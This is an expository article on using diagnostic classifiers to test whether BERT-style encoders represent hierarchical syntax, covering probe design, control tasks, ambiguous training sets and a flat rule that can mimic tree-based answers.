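# Diagnostic Classifiers for Hierarchical Syntax in BERT-Style Encoders: Design, Controls and Interpretation

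## What a diagnostic classifier tests, and what hierarchical structure means

A diagnostic classifier, or probe, is a small model trained to predict one property from the internal vectors (long lists of numbers) of a larger neural network, which stays fixed during the training. In work on language, the property is usually grammatical, such as a word's part of speech or whether the subject is singular or plural. BERT, a network that Google published in 2018, produces a vector for each word in a sentence. Researchers have used probes to test whether these vectors reflect the sentence's grammatical tree or only its word order.

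Much of the evidence concerns BERT, although it is old by 2026 standards. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT and today's chatbots. BERT alone accounted for 30 per cent of the results, and BERT and its variants together accounted for 58 per cent.

### Trees and word order

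Take the sentence "the cat that can meow will sleep", an example from a study of BERT by Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), *Open Sesame*. Its words group into phrases, and the phrases into larger phrases. A constituency tree records the grouping:

```
sentence
├── noun phrase
│   ├── the
│   ├── cat
│   └── relative clause: that can meow
└── verb phrase: will sleep
```

The relative clause has its own subject ("that", which stands for the cat), auxiliary or helping verb ("can") and main verb ("meow"), and the whole clause is inside the noun phrase. The verb phrase "will sleep" applies to the whole noun phrase, whose central word is "cat".

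Jurafsky and Martin (2021), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a dependency tree as a set of directed grammatical relations between pairs of words. The tree has no nodes for phrases. Every word except the root depends on exactly one other word, its head.

| Word | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| the | cat | determiner |
| cat | sleep | subject |
| that | meow | subject |
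| can | meow | auxiliary |
| meow | cat | relative clause |
| will | sleep | auxiliary |
| sleep | (root) | |

The table follows a common convention that treats an auxiliary as a dependent of its main verb. Other dependency grammars make the finite verb the root, so "cat" depends directly on "will". Under both conventions, "will" and "cat" belong to the main clause, while "can" belongs to the clause embedded in it.

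Counting words gives a different answer, since "can" comes two words after "cat" and "will" comes four words after it. English grammar follows the tree. To turn "the cat that can meow will sleep" into a question, a speaker moves "will" to the front, giving "will the cat that can meow sleep?" Moving "can" instead gives "can the cat that meow will sleep?", which is ungrammatical. Agreement also follows the tree. In "the cat that the dogs have chased is asleep", the verb "is" agrees with the singular "cat" even though the plural "dogs" is closer. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) calls subject-verb agreement a classic structural dependency, because any number of words can separate the subject from its verb. In one of its examples, seven tokens, including two plural nouns, come between a singular subject and its verb.

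A linear rule refers to word order, such as "pick the first auxiliary", while a hierarchical rule refers to position in the tree, such as "pick the auxiliary of the main clause". Both rules select "will" in "the cat will sleep". In the longer sentence, the linear rule selects "can", so "can" is a distractor, a word that a wrong rule would pick.

### How BERT turns a sentence into vectors

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces. Common words are single pieces, and rarer words are split into several. The software puts a special classification token at the front of the text and a separator token at the end. Each token's input embedding, or layer 0, is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the word piece, one for its position, and one for its segment, which marks which sentence the token belongs to when BERT is given two. The input embeddings contain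 no tree, because the one for "will" at a given position is the same whatever the other words are. As Lin and colleagues point out, any hierarchical information in BERT's later vectors therefore has to come from the layers above.

Those layers mix information between tokens by means of attention. For each token i, a layer multiplies the incoming vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query of token i with the key of every token j:

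weight(i, j) = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors and softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The output for token i is the weighted sum of all the value vectors. If the weight from "will" to "cat" is large, the new vector for "will" contains a good deal of what the vector for "cat" held. Several such computations, called heads, run side by side in each layer with different matrices. A small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately, and the result passes to the next layer.

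BERT-base has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers, 12 heads per layer and 110 million parameters. BERT-large has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers, 16 heads per layer and 340 million parameters. If each of the seven words in the example is a single token, BERT-base produces nine vectors per layer, counting the two special tokens, and 117 in total, counting layer 0. Each vector above layer 0 is a contextual embedding, because it depends on the tokens to its left and right.

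Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, without giving it any syntax trees. The main task was to predict tokens selected at random from the text, 15 per cent of the total. The training procedure replaces 80 per cent of the selected tokens with a mask token and 10 per cent with a random token, and leaves the other 10 per cent unchanged. BERT has to predict each original token from the final vector at its position. A second task was to judge whether one passage really followed another. If the verb is hidden in "the cat that the dogs have chased is asleep", the prediction improves if the vector at that position encodes the grammatical number of its subject, "cat". This gives some reason to expect hierarchical information in the vectors. But in a great many sentences the noun nearest the verb has the same number as the subject, so a network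 could do well on them with linear rules.

### The classifier

To probe BERT, a researcher freezes all its weights, runs labelled sentences through it, and stores the vector h of each token at one layer together with a label y. If the property is "is the main auxiliary", y is 1 for "will" and 0 for the six other words. The simplest probe for such labels is logistic regression:

p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

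Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is one extra number, so a probe on BERT-base has 769 learned parameters. The function σ maps the weighted sum to the range from 0 to 1. Together, w and b define a flat boundary through a 768-dimensional space, with p above one half on one side and below it on the other.

Training adjusts w and b to make the cross-entropy loss small:

L = −Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

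If the probe gives "will" a probability of 0.8, that word adds −log 0.8, about 0.22, to the loss. If it also gives "can" a probability of 0.6, that mistake adds −log(1 − 0.6), about 0.92. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, note that fitting a linear probe with this loss is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The researcher then scores the trained probe on held-out sentences.

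Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes probing with two functions. A model f turns an input x into vectors f_l(x) at layer l, and a classifier g maps those vectors to a property z. The score depends on f, g and the labelled data, and much of the later dispute about probing concerns how to separate their effects.

"Encoded" also needs care. Alain and Bengio cite the data processing inequality, by which no layer can contain more information about the input than the layer before it. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same photograph printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture is useful to someone who has to run from the lion. Likewise, the seven words in order already determine the tree for anyone who knows English grammar. A linear probe measures whether a single token's vector represents the word's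 place in the tree in a form that a flat boundary can separate.

### Where the method came from

Belinkov traces probing to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on static word vectors, which are the same in every sentence. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) trained classifiers to recover simple properties from whole-sentence vectors, namely the sentence's length, its words and their order. The length task had eight classes, and always guessing the most common one gave 20.1 per cent accuracy. Classifiers recovered the length in 82 to 87 per cent of cases from the sentence vectors of a recurrent network, which takes in one word at a time and updates a running vector. Plain averages of word vectors gave 45 to 65 per cent, which surprised the researchers because an average should not reveal how many items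 went into it. They found that the averaged vector's norm shrinks as the sentence gets longer, because the random components cancel out, and the classifier could use this to predict length.

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, extended the list to ten tasks, two of which concern trees directly. In one, the classifier predicts the sequence of phrases just below the top of the constituency tree. In the other, it predicts the tree's depth, from 5 to 12 levels. Long sentences tend to have deep trees, so the researchers sampled sentences in a way that removed this correlation; one sampled sentence has 22 tokens but only five levels. Always guessing the most common depth scored 17.9 per cent, while a classifier using vectors from the better of two recurrent encoders trained to translate English into French scored 51.7 per cent. The researchers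 estimated a realistic ceiling of 84 per cent, the share of their automatic parses that a linguist found correct.

Alain and Bengio attached linear classifiers, which they called probes, to every layer of image-recognition networks. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. In one of these networks, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell at almost every step, from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last block. Studies that compare the layers of BERT use the same design.

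The name "diagnostic classifier" comes from *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, a paper from Amsterdam by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017). To study hierarchy in isolation, they used arithmetic expressions made up of whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus and minus signs, and brackets. They trained recurrent networks with 15 hidden units to read an expression symbol by symbol and output its value. Most of the gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks also handled expressions of lengths absent from the training data, though their error grew with length.

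There are at least two ways to do such sums from left to right. A recursive strategy works out each bracket separately and stores the unfinished outer results on a stack. A cumulative strategy adds each number to a running total or subtracts it on arrival, and otherwise stores only the signs that apply to the open brackets. After the 3 in (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), the recursive strategy's current result is −1, the value of the innermost bracket so far, while the cumulative strategy's total is 6, because the outer minus flips the signs to give 5 − 2 + 3.

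Hupkes and colleagues computed both series of intermediate values and trained linear probes to predict each from the hidden vectors of their best gated network. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the cumulative values and at 0.52 with the recursive ones. A probe for the current sign was 93 per cent accurate on expressions of that length. The researchers concluded that the network roughly followed the cumulative strategy.

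This comparison is better evidence than one high score, because both hypotheses were tested with the same type of probe on the same vectors and differ only in the intermediate steps to the answer. The fit was still imperfect. The predicted values changed smoothly where the cumulative strategy jumps, and the probes did badly on expressions that nest to the right, which should have been easiest to follow because the strategy doesn't need its stack for them. The paper doesn't explain the poor results on these expressions.

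### From a good score to a claim about the model

When a probe succeeds, people want to infer that the vectors encode the property. Conneau and colleagues state this inference in almost those words for verb tense. Adi and colleagues reason from failure, arguing that if no classifier can recover a property, the vector does not encode it, or does not encode it in a useful form. That qualification matters because a linear probe can miss information that a more flexible one would find. A probe's success can also mislead, in three ways.

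A classifier may score well without having learned anything about grammar. In the example sentence, only one word in seven is the main auxiliary, so a classifier that answers "no" to every word is right 86 per cent of the time. Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. With these labels it would beat the constant "no" by only two points, but on the eight length classes of Adi and colleagues it would be excellent.

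The classifier may also have learned the task by itself. If the vectors preserve every word's identity, a flexible enough probe with enough labelled examples can learn almost any labelling from them, much as it could from the raw text. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and trained probes on vectors from ELMo, a recurrent predecessor of BERT. A probe with one hidden layer got 92.8 per cent of the arbitrary labels right, compared with 97.3 per cent for real parts of speech. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also warns that high accuracy may reflect the capacity of the classifier.

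Finally, the information may be present but unused. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense. Tense therefore could not help with the judgement. Yet a probe recovered tense from one encoder's vectors with 82.8 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. Accuracy was 82.9 per cent when the same encoder was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Most of the tense information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors, because in a further test accuracy dropped from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent when the word vectors were initialised randomly.

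None of those encoders was a transformer, and models do sometimes use the information that a probe can decode. Giulianelli and colleagues used trained probes to adjust a recurrent language model's hidden vectors partway through difficult sentences, and the model then chose the right verb form much more often.

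## Choosing sentences that separate tree position from word order

A probe that finds the main auxiliary in ordinary text may have learned only to find the first auxiliary, because the two are the same word in most English sentences. They differ in sentences such as "the cat that can meow will sleep", where the first auxiliary is "can" and the main auxiliary is "will". If one test sentence in a hundred is like this, a probe that always picks the first auxiliary scores 99 per cent and one that always picks the main auxiliary scores 100. Random error can easily hide that difference.

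Counts of questions suggest that one in a hundred is too high. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2002 estimate by Legate and Yang that fewer than 0.1 per cent of sentences addressed to children are questions that distinguish the two rules. The paper's own count, in a corpus made up mostly of transcribed speech, is 0.22 per cent.

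### Chomsky's argument

Noam Chomsky based an argument about children on the rarity of sentences that distinguish a linear rule from a hierarchical one. A child hears pairs such as "my walrus can giggle" and "can my walrus giggle?", which fit both rules, and may never hear a question that rules out the linear one. Yet children end up with the hierarchical rule, so Chomsky concluded that they must have an innate preference for rules about structure. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. In a 1987 experiment by Crain and Nakayama, children between three and five made many mistakes with questions that distinguish the two rules, but usually ones that a hierarchical rule allows, such as moving a copy of the correct auxiliary and leaving the original in place.

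Critics dispute the premise that children's input is too poor. Pullum and Scholz found the decisive sentences in newspapers and literature, and arguably in speech to children. Others argue that a child could learn from the rest of the language that grammar is hierarchical, and apply this to questions.

The argument also suggests an experiment that works for any learner, even if the argument is wrong about children. The researcher trains the learner on an ambiguous training set, where both rules give the same answer for every sentence, and then tests it on a generalization set, where the rules give different answers. The training labels fit both rules equally well, so any preference for one rule must come from the learner itself or from something it learned earlier.

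### Question formation in small networks

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, ran this experiment on recurrent networks. They wrote a grammar for a fragment of English with a 66-word vocabulary and used it to generate 120,000 training examples. A marker at the end of each sentence indicated whether the network should copy the sentence or turn it into a question. During training, the networks copied sentences with a relative clause on the subject, such as "the newt who will sleep can confuse my yak", but never turned them into questions. Copying made the sentence type familiar without revealing which auxiliary moves. The generalization set consisted of 10,000 questions of the withheld type.

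McCoy and colleagues compared three kinds of recurrent unit, each with and without attention, and trained each of the six architectures from 100 random initializations. On new sentences of the types seen in training, five of the six architectures got more than 94 per cent of outputs exactly right. On the withheld questions, even the best architecture got the whole question right only about 13 per cent of the time, with many errors such as repeated words. They therefore scored only the first word, which is the auxiliary the network moved.

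Only the gated recurrent unit with attention had a strong tendency to move the main auxiliary. Without attention, the same unit moved the first auxiliary nearly every time. Results also depended on the random starting point. Most of the long short-term memory (LSTM) networks with attention did badly, but one was almost perfect. In a second version of the language, the auxiliaries were "do", "does" and their negatives, which must agree with their subjects. All six architectures moved the main auxiliary more often in this version, probably because agreement is another clue to the hierarchy.

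McCoy and colleagues then trained linear probes on the single vector into which each network had compressed the sentence. The probes recovered the main auxiliary well from five of the six architectures, including those that nearly always followed the wrong rule and moved the first auxiliary. The one successful architecture differed from the others in that probes did poorly at recovering the sentence's fourth word from its vectors. The researchers suggest that it generalized better because it ignored linear information, not because it encoded more hierarchy.

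The copied sentences strongly affect which rule a network learns. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers on the same ambiguous questions and varied only the sentences to be copied, using 50 random seeds for each mixture. When none of the copied sentences had a relative clause between subject and verb, none of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule. When all of them did, the networks strongly favoured it. With some mixtures the result depended on the seed, and the runs that stabilised ended near either 0 or 100 per cent. A network's "preference" in this design therefore depends on all its training data, including sentences with no bearing on the labelled task.

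Training on natural text gives mixed results. Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, trained LSTMs and transformers on about nine million words of speech to children. When given six versions of each question, the networks preferred a version built at least partly on word order more than 70 per cent of the time. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, trained small transformers on Wikipedia text in four languages and then on English text, after removing the sentences that favour hierarchical agreement from both. The models chose the correct English verb form in 51 to 56 per cent of test pairs, where guessing gives 50. In the study by Yang and colleagues, small transformers trained on 10 to 100 million words of mostly child-oriented text scored 52 to 56 per cent on question formation. GPT-2, trained on far more text, scored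 79 per cent, and GPT-5.4, a large commercial model, scored above 90 per cent on every kind of sentence in the benchmark.

### Ambiguous sentences for the probe

In all these experiments the network itself learns from the ambiguous data. Lin and colleagues instead trained only the probe on ambiguous examples and kept BERT's weights frozen. BERT had already been trained on billions of words, presumably including many sentences in which the first auxiliary is not the main one.

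They generated sentences from a small grammar: 40,000 for training, 10,000 for development and 10,000 for the generalization set.

| Set | Example | Main auxiliary | First auxiliary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and development | the cat will sleep | will | will |
| Training and development | the cat will eat the fish that can swim | will | will |
| Generalization | the cat that can meow will sleep | will | can |
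| Generalization | the cat that can meow will eat the fish that can swim | will | can |

The last sentence also rules out a strategy of picking the last auxiliary, because "will" is the second of three. Yedetore and colleagues note that one of their tests did not rule this out, since a model could have passed by relating the auxiliary at the front of the question to the last one in the statement. Their models failed the test anyway.

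Lin and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer of BERT-base and BERT-large, and one for the input embeddings. Each probe was a single perceptron with a sigmoid output, the same form as the logistic regression described earlier, trained for one pass through the data. Its only input was the vector of one token. At test time, the researchers ran the probe on every token in the sentence and took the highest-scoring token as its answer.

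The argument depends on giving the classifier only one token's vector at a time. A classifier with access to the whole sentence could compute the answer itself by finding the relative clause, skipping it and picking the next auxiliary. A perceptron that receives only the vector for "will" cannot compare it with the vector for "can". If it gives "will" the higher score, the two vectors must already differ in a way that reflects the words' roles, or something correlated with those roles.

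The ambiguous training set also makes the test stricter. Both rules fit the training labels, so the probe will tend to learn whichever signal is easiest to use in the vectors. Word order is an easy signal in the lowest layers, where a linear probe can approximate the linear rule by giving auxiliaries a high score and subtracting a little for each step to the right. A high score on the generalization set therefore means that the vectors contain a signal for the right answer that is at least as easy to use as position. A low score is harder to interpret, because the hierarchical information may be present but weaker than the linear information, and a probe trained on unambiguous examples might still find it.

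### The main auxiliary

On the development set, where both rules work, the probes for both models were almost perfect at every layer. On the generalization set, accuracy rose steeply over the first four layers. Past layer 5 it was above 85 per cent for both models, and the BERT-base probe was close to perfect from layer 4 to layer 11. Accuracy then declined slowly towards the top layers.

In almost every error, the probes chose the first auxiliary, the one inside the relative clause. They hardly ever picked a noun or a verb. Lin and colleagues attribute this to part-of-speech information, which is prominent in BERT's vectors because it is important for predicting words. One would also expect these errors if the linear rule's answer and the correct answer were the only likely choices.

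The researchers concluded that BERT's vectors encode whether a word is the main auxiliary, and that this syntactic information is prominent enough for a simple probe to recover. They attribute the rise and fall in the probe's accuracy across layers to abstraction, a conjecture they did not test separately. On this account, a token's vector in the lowest layers contains too little information about the sentence, while near the top it may contain so much that details about the individual token become harder to recover. A companion experiment, in which probes had to find the n-th token of a sentence, suggested that BERT-base loses much of its positional information after layer 3.

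### The subject noun

The second task was to find the subject noun. In the training sentences, such as "the bee can sting the boy", it was always the first noun. The generalization set had two kinds of sentence in which the subject noun was not first: compounds ("the queen bee can sting") and possessives ("the queen's bee can sting"). In both, the subject noun is "bee" and the distractor is "queen".

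| Test | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Main auxiliary | near perfect, layers 4 to 11 | above 85 per cent past layer 5 |
| Subject noun, compounds | near perfect in later layers | consistently below 50 per cent |
| Subject noun, possessives | poor | poor |

BERT-large's probes failed on compounds by picking the object of the sentence, which neither rule would select. Lin and colleagues say they cannot explain this.

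For the possessives, the researchers propose an explanation based on the token "'s". BERT's tokenizer always splits it off, and the same token can be a contracted verb, as in "she's sleeping". If BERT's vectors encode the "'s" in "the queen's bee" partly as a verb, then "queen" looks like its subject. If this is right, BERT relies on local cues to find phrases and has no single consistent representation of the whole sentence's structure, which is in tension with the conclusion from the auxiliary task. Accuracy on possessives did rise slowly over the layers, which the researchers take as a possible sign of a more abstract representation that BERT never fully forms.

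In the published grammar, the compound and possessive sentences also differ in vocabulary, which Lin and colleagues do not discuss. The compounds come from a list of six: "worker bee", "worker ant", "race horse", "queen bee", "german dog" and "house cat". The nouns used in the training sentences include all of their second words but none of their first, so "bee" was often labelled as a subject in training and "queen" never appeared. Both nouns in the possessives come from the training vocabulary. A probe that had partly memorized which words can be subjects would therefore do well on the compounds and badly on the possessives, as the probes on BERT-base did. Memorization cannot be the whole explanation, because word identity is available from the input embeddings onwards and accuracy on the compounds still rose over the first layers. But the possibility of partial memorization makes the success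 on compounds weaker evidence for hierarchy. A better test would use many compounds whose parts both occur as subjects in training.

### A flat rule that gives the same answers

The auxiliary task avoids this problem because the same four auxiliaries ("can", "will", "would" and "could") appear in every auxiliary position. Its weakness is in the relative clauses. The following analysis is new and based only on the grammar published by Lin and colleagues.

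The ambiguous training set already contains embedded auxiliaries, such as "can" in "the cat will eat the fish that can swim", which is labelled 0. If the generator picked among the options of each grammar rule with equal probability, about one training sentence in six, or some 6,700 in total, trains the probe to label an auxiliary in a relative clause 0. Both "pick the first auxiliary" and "reject auxiliaries in relative clauses" fit these examples, and the second rule requires much less information than a full syntax tree.

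It can be stated without mentioning clauses. Call "who" and "that" relativizers, and call any verb that is not an auxiliary an ordinary verb. The flat rule is:

*An auxiliary is the main one unless a relativizer comes before it with no ordinary verb in between.*

One on/off switch is enough to apply it. Reading from left to right, a relativizer turns the switch on and an ordinary verb turns it off. Any auxiliary that comes while the switch is off counts as main. Here is the longest example from the generalization set:

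```
the cat that  can       meow  will   eat  the fish that  can       swim
        ON    embedded  OFF   main   OFF            ON    embedded  OFF
```

The switch never fails on these data, because the grammar allows only three forms of relative clause:

```
relativizer + auxiliary + verb                    that can meow
relativizer + noun phrase + auxiliary + verb      that the dog can kick
relativizer + auxiliary + verb + noun phrase      that can kick the dog
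```

The noun phrases inside the relative clauses may contain adjectives but no further relative clauses. In each form of relative clause, the relativizer turns the switch on, the auxiliary follows while it is on, and the verb turns it off. The main auxiliary comes either before any relativizer or after a complete relative clause, so the switch is always off at that point. The flat rule is therefore right on every sentence the grammar can produce, in both the training and generalization sets.

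A perceptron that takes one token's vector as input could use this rule if the auxiliary's vector contained the state of the switch. An attention head could supply that state by giving a large weight to the nearest relativizer or verb to the left. It is unknown whether BERT does this, but the experiment cannot exclude it.

To separate the flat rule from the tree, one relative clause has to interrupt another:

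"the cat that the dog that can swim will kick could sleep"

Here the dog can swim, the dog will kick the cat, and the cat could sleep. The main auxiliary is "could". The word "swim" turns the switch off while the outer relative clause is still unfinished, so the flat rule also accepts "will". Nesting alone does not make the flat rule fail. It still gives the right answer for "the cat that can kick the dog that can swim will sleep", because the inner clause comes at the end of the outer one.

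| Sentence | First-auxiliary rule | Flat rule | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cat will eat the fish that can swim | will | will | will |
| the cat that can meow will sleep | can | will | will |
| the cat that can kick the dog that can swim will sleep | can | will | will |
| the cat that the dog that can swim will kick could sleep | can | will, could | could |
| the cat the dog can kick will sleep | can | can, will | will |

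Since the flat rule accepts two words in the fourth sentence, a researcher should compare the probe's scores for all three auxiliaries, not just record the highest. "Will" should score as low as "can" if the vectors reflect the tree, and about as high as "could" if they reflect the switch.

People also find such sentences hard to understand, so a failure by BERT would not show much. The last sentence in the table is easier to read. It has no relativizer to turn the switch on, so the flat rule accepts both auxiliaries. Yang and colleagues include such questions in their benchmark ("can the man the boy did see explain?"), and their small transformers stayed close to chance on them even after training on 100 million words. BERT had far more training, so its probes might well pass.

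Replacing the switch with a counter would handle the nested sentence too. The counter goes up by one at each relativizer and down by one at each ordinary verb, never below zero. This rule would still fail on the sentence without a relativizer. Counting open clauses already means tracking depth in the tree, so a probe that needed the counter would be good evidence of hierarchical information.

The result on the main auxiliary still supports a narrower claim. BERT's vectors distinguish an auxiliary in a relative clause from one in the main clause, even when the relative clause comes first, so the probes did not simply follow word order. This requires some information about where the relative clause ends, which is part of what a tree records. The experiment does not show that the vectors represent relative clauses inside other relative clauses. The experiment by McCoy and colleagues has the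 same limit, since they state in their supplement that relative clauses in their language never contain other relative clauses.

### When the encoder learns from the ambiguous data

Warstadt and Bowman (2020), in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, applied the ambiguous design to BERT-large without freezing it. They put a classifier on top and trained the two together (fine-tuning). In one of their four tasks, the model had to separate correct questions from incorrect ones. The relative clause belonged to the subject in the training examples ("has the man who is going seen the cat?") and to the object in the test examples ("has the man seen the cat who is going?"). All 20 runs classified more than 99 per cent of the test pairs correctly. Guessing would give 25 per cent, because both members of a pair have to be right.

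In most runs, BERT-large also generalized in line with the structural rule on two other tasks, one about reflexive pronouns and one about the tense of an embedded verb. On the fourth task, about words such as "any" that need a negation, the median score was about zero.

Warstadt and Bowman say that no experiment can eliminate every surface rule that happens to fit, and they call this a fundamental limitation of the design. They excluded one such rule, based on a relativizer directly followed by an auxiliary. For the rest, they argue statistically that if an arbitrary surface rule has a one in four chance of matching the structural rule on any one task, the chance of it doing so on at least three tasks out of four is about 5 per cent. This calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, but they may not be. The question and tense tasks both depend on telling a relative clause from a main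 clause, so a switch like the one above could help with both.

The larger study, *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), introduced the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS). It pairs four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 ambiguous tasks. In each task, the two features always go together in the training set but conflict in the test set. One linguistic feature, whether the main verb ends in "-ing", is close to the main-auxiliary task. It is present in "cats who eat mice are purring" but not in "cats who are eating mice purr". A surface feature might be whether the sentence contains "the".

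The score is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic feature:

LBS = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

LBS stands for linguistic bias score. TP and TN count the sentences that the model correctly labels as having or lacking the linguistic feature, and FP and FN count those it wrongly labels as having or lacking it. A model that always follows the linguistic feature scores 1, and one that always follows the surface feature scores −1, because each test sentence has one feature but not the other.

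Warstadt and colleagues also chose their sentences more carefully than the earlier studies did. They used different templates for the training and test sentences, so that a model cannot succeed by recognizing a template. Some sentences nest one clause inside another, as in "these men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase". The flat rule, applied to verbs, would accept both "hating" and "destroyed" as main verbs here, the latter because "sang" comes between "who" and "destroyed".

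They fine-tuned 13 versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Twelve were pretrained on between one million and one billion words each, and the thirteenth was the public RoBERTa-base, pretrained on about 30 billion. Before testing which features the models preferred, they used unambiguous tasks to check that each model could learn each feature in isolation. Most could, even after little pretraining, but models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words had trouble learning two linguistic features, the presence of an adjective and a particular verb construction.

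On the ambiguous tasks, all twelve smaller models mostly followed the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-base showed a consistent preference for the linguistic feature, though it still often followed the surface one. The researchers then replaced a small share of the training data with examples that contradicted the surface feature. The models pretrained on a billion words switched to the linguistic feature when this share was between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent, and those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words switched between 0.3 and 1 per cent. The models pretrained on one million words never fully switched.

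MSGS measures what an encoder tends to learn from new examples when all its weights can change. The probes of Lin and colleagues measure which signal is easiest to read from fixed vectors. These can differ, since the smaller RoBERTa models could learn the position of the main verb when the labels required it, but usually relied on a simpler feature when that also fit the labels.

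## Choosing the vectors and the form of the classifier

BERT-base produces 117 vectors for a nine-token input, so a researcher first has to decide which to probe. Finding the main auxiliary requires one label per word, so the natural input is each word's own vector. Some studies instead use one vector for the whole sentence, either the classification token's vector or the average of all the token vectors. A sentence vector suits a property of the whole sentence, such as the depth of its tree, but a researcher cannot tell from a good score which words' vectors held the information.

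Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar found in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) that averaging BERT-base's token vectors did at least as well as using the classification token at most layers. They used the gradient of the classifier's output to estimate how much each token contributed. When the task was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the contributions of those two words rose sharply after the swap. When the task was to tell whether the object was singular or plural, articles and the plural ending "s" were among the largest contributors. A property that a classifier detects in a sentence vector may therefore come from only one or two tokens.

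### Matching word pieces to words

Most labels come from treebanks, which are collections of sentences with their syntax trees. Treebanks divide text into words, but BERT divides it into word pieces, so the researcher has to align the two versions before training. A shift of one position would attach a word's label to its neighbour's vector. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "pineapples", which is one word in the treebank but two pieces, "pinea" and "pples", for the encoder. Tenney and colleagues align the versions by byte-level edit distance, then assign each labelled word or phrase all the pieces from the first to the last that overlap with it.

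A word split into several pieces has several vectors, and the choice among them can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. In *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021) probed a multilingual BERT for the case of Finnish nouns. Accuracy was 33.0 per cent with the first piece and 90.7 per cent with the last, presumably because Finnish marks case with endings. Averaging the vectors can also be less accurate than using the last one. In *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024), probes on another multilingual model scored 82.6 per cent with the last piece and 75.3 per cent with the average.

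The effect is smaller for English syntax. Ács and colleagues found that multilingual BERT's tokenizer split only 14 per cent of the English words in their data, compared with 67 per cent of the Finnish ones. They also cite two earlier parsing studies in which the choice of piece made no difference. The main-auxiliary task requires no such choice, since "can" and "will" are common enough to be single pieces.

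### One layer or several

A researcher can train a separate probe on each layer or let one probe combine them. Tenney and colleagues used a learned mixture:

e_i = γ Σ_l s_l h_i^l

Here h_i^l is the vector of token i at layer l, the weights s_l are learned for each task, and γ scales the result. The mixture for BERT-base had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 95.1 on naming dependency relations, compared with 93.0 for the top layer joined to the input embedding. The mixture is better for finding out whether the information is anywhere in the network, and separate probes are better for locating it.

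Picking the best of 12 layers by test score overstates the result, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) chose each model's layer by its score on one corpus and then applied the probe to different sentences. It also subtracted each word's input embedding from its later vectors to reduce the influence of the word's own meaning.

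These studies keep the encoder frozen, because fine-tuning could add information to the vectors that pretraining had not put there.

### What goes into the classifier

Lin and colleagues gave their probes one token's vector at a time, so the probes could not themselves locate the relative clause and skip it. Words were compared only by selecting the highest score, a step that has no trained parameters and so could not learn grammar.

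A wider input lets the classifier do more of the work:

| Input | What the classifier could work out without help from the encoder's context |
|---|---|
| One token | what the word and its position usually imply |
| Two tokens | which relation usually holds between two such words, and how far apart they are |
| A labelled span | where a phrase begins and ends, and its internal structure |
| The whole sentence | in principle, the whole tree |

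Tenney and colleagues trained probes on ELMo's context-free word vectors, then let the probes combine each vector with those of its neighbours. Including one neighbour on each side closed 72 per cent of the gap between the context-free probes and full ELMo, averaged over all tasks. With two neighbours on each side, the probe matched full ELMo at labelling phrases. A probe that sees neighbouring vectors could therefore do well on many syntactic tasks even if the encoder contributed only word identity.

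### Probes for pairs and spans

A dependency connects two words, so a probe for dependencies needs at least two vectors. The bilinear probe of Hewitt and Liang picks a head for word i by scoring every word j in the sentence:

p(j is the head of i) = softmax over j of (h_jᵀ A h_i)

The learned part is the matrix A, which for BERT-base would have 768 × 768 = 589,824 parameters, compared with 769 for the one-token probe. Swapping i and j generally changes the score, so the probe can distinguish a head from its dependent. The probe picks each word's head independently, so the choices need not form a tree.

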